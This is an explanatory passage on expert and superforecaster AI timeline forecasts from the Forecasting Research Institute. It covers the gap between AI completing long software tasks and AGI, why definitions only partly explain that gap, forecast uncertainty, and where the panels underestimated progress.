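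The panels in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, expected a much longer gap between AI completing long software tasks and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) expected it by 2028. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

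Different definitions explain part of the gap of about 20 years. The institute's standard for AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far harder than finishing a day's programming. But the white-collar forecast by Lifland and colleagues has a similarly high standard, so definitions don't explain why the gap is so large. People who expected coding skills to transfer easily to other fields, or data shortages to disappear once AI could do research, would probably predict a much shorter gap.

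The panels also answered before METR published its report, and their forecasts did not assume that development would continue without a deliberate slowdown. They may also disagree with Lifland and colleagues about computing power or whether AI research can accelerate itself at all. Medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier paper on the institute's expert panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

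The panels have been too cautious about work that is easy to check. In June their median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview's was already about four hours. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant. These misses are a good reason to expect the next milestones in software and mathematics sooner than the panels do. They are much weaker evidence that AGI will follow soon after those milestones.
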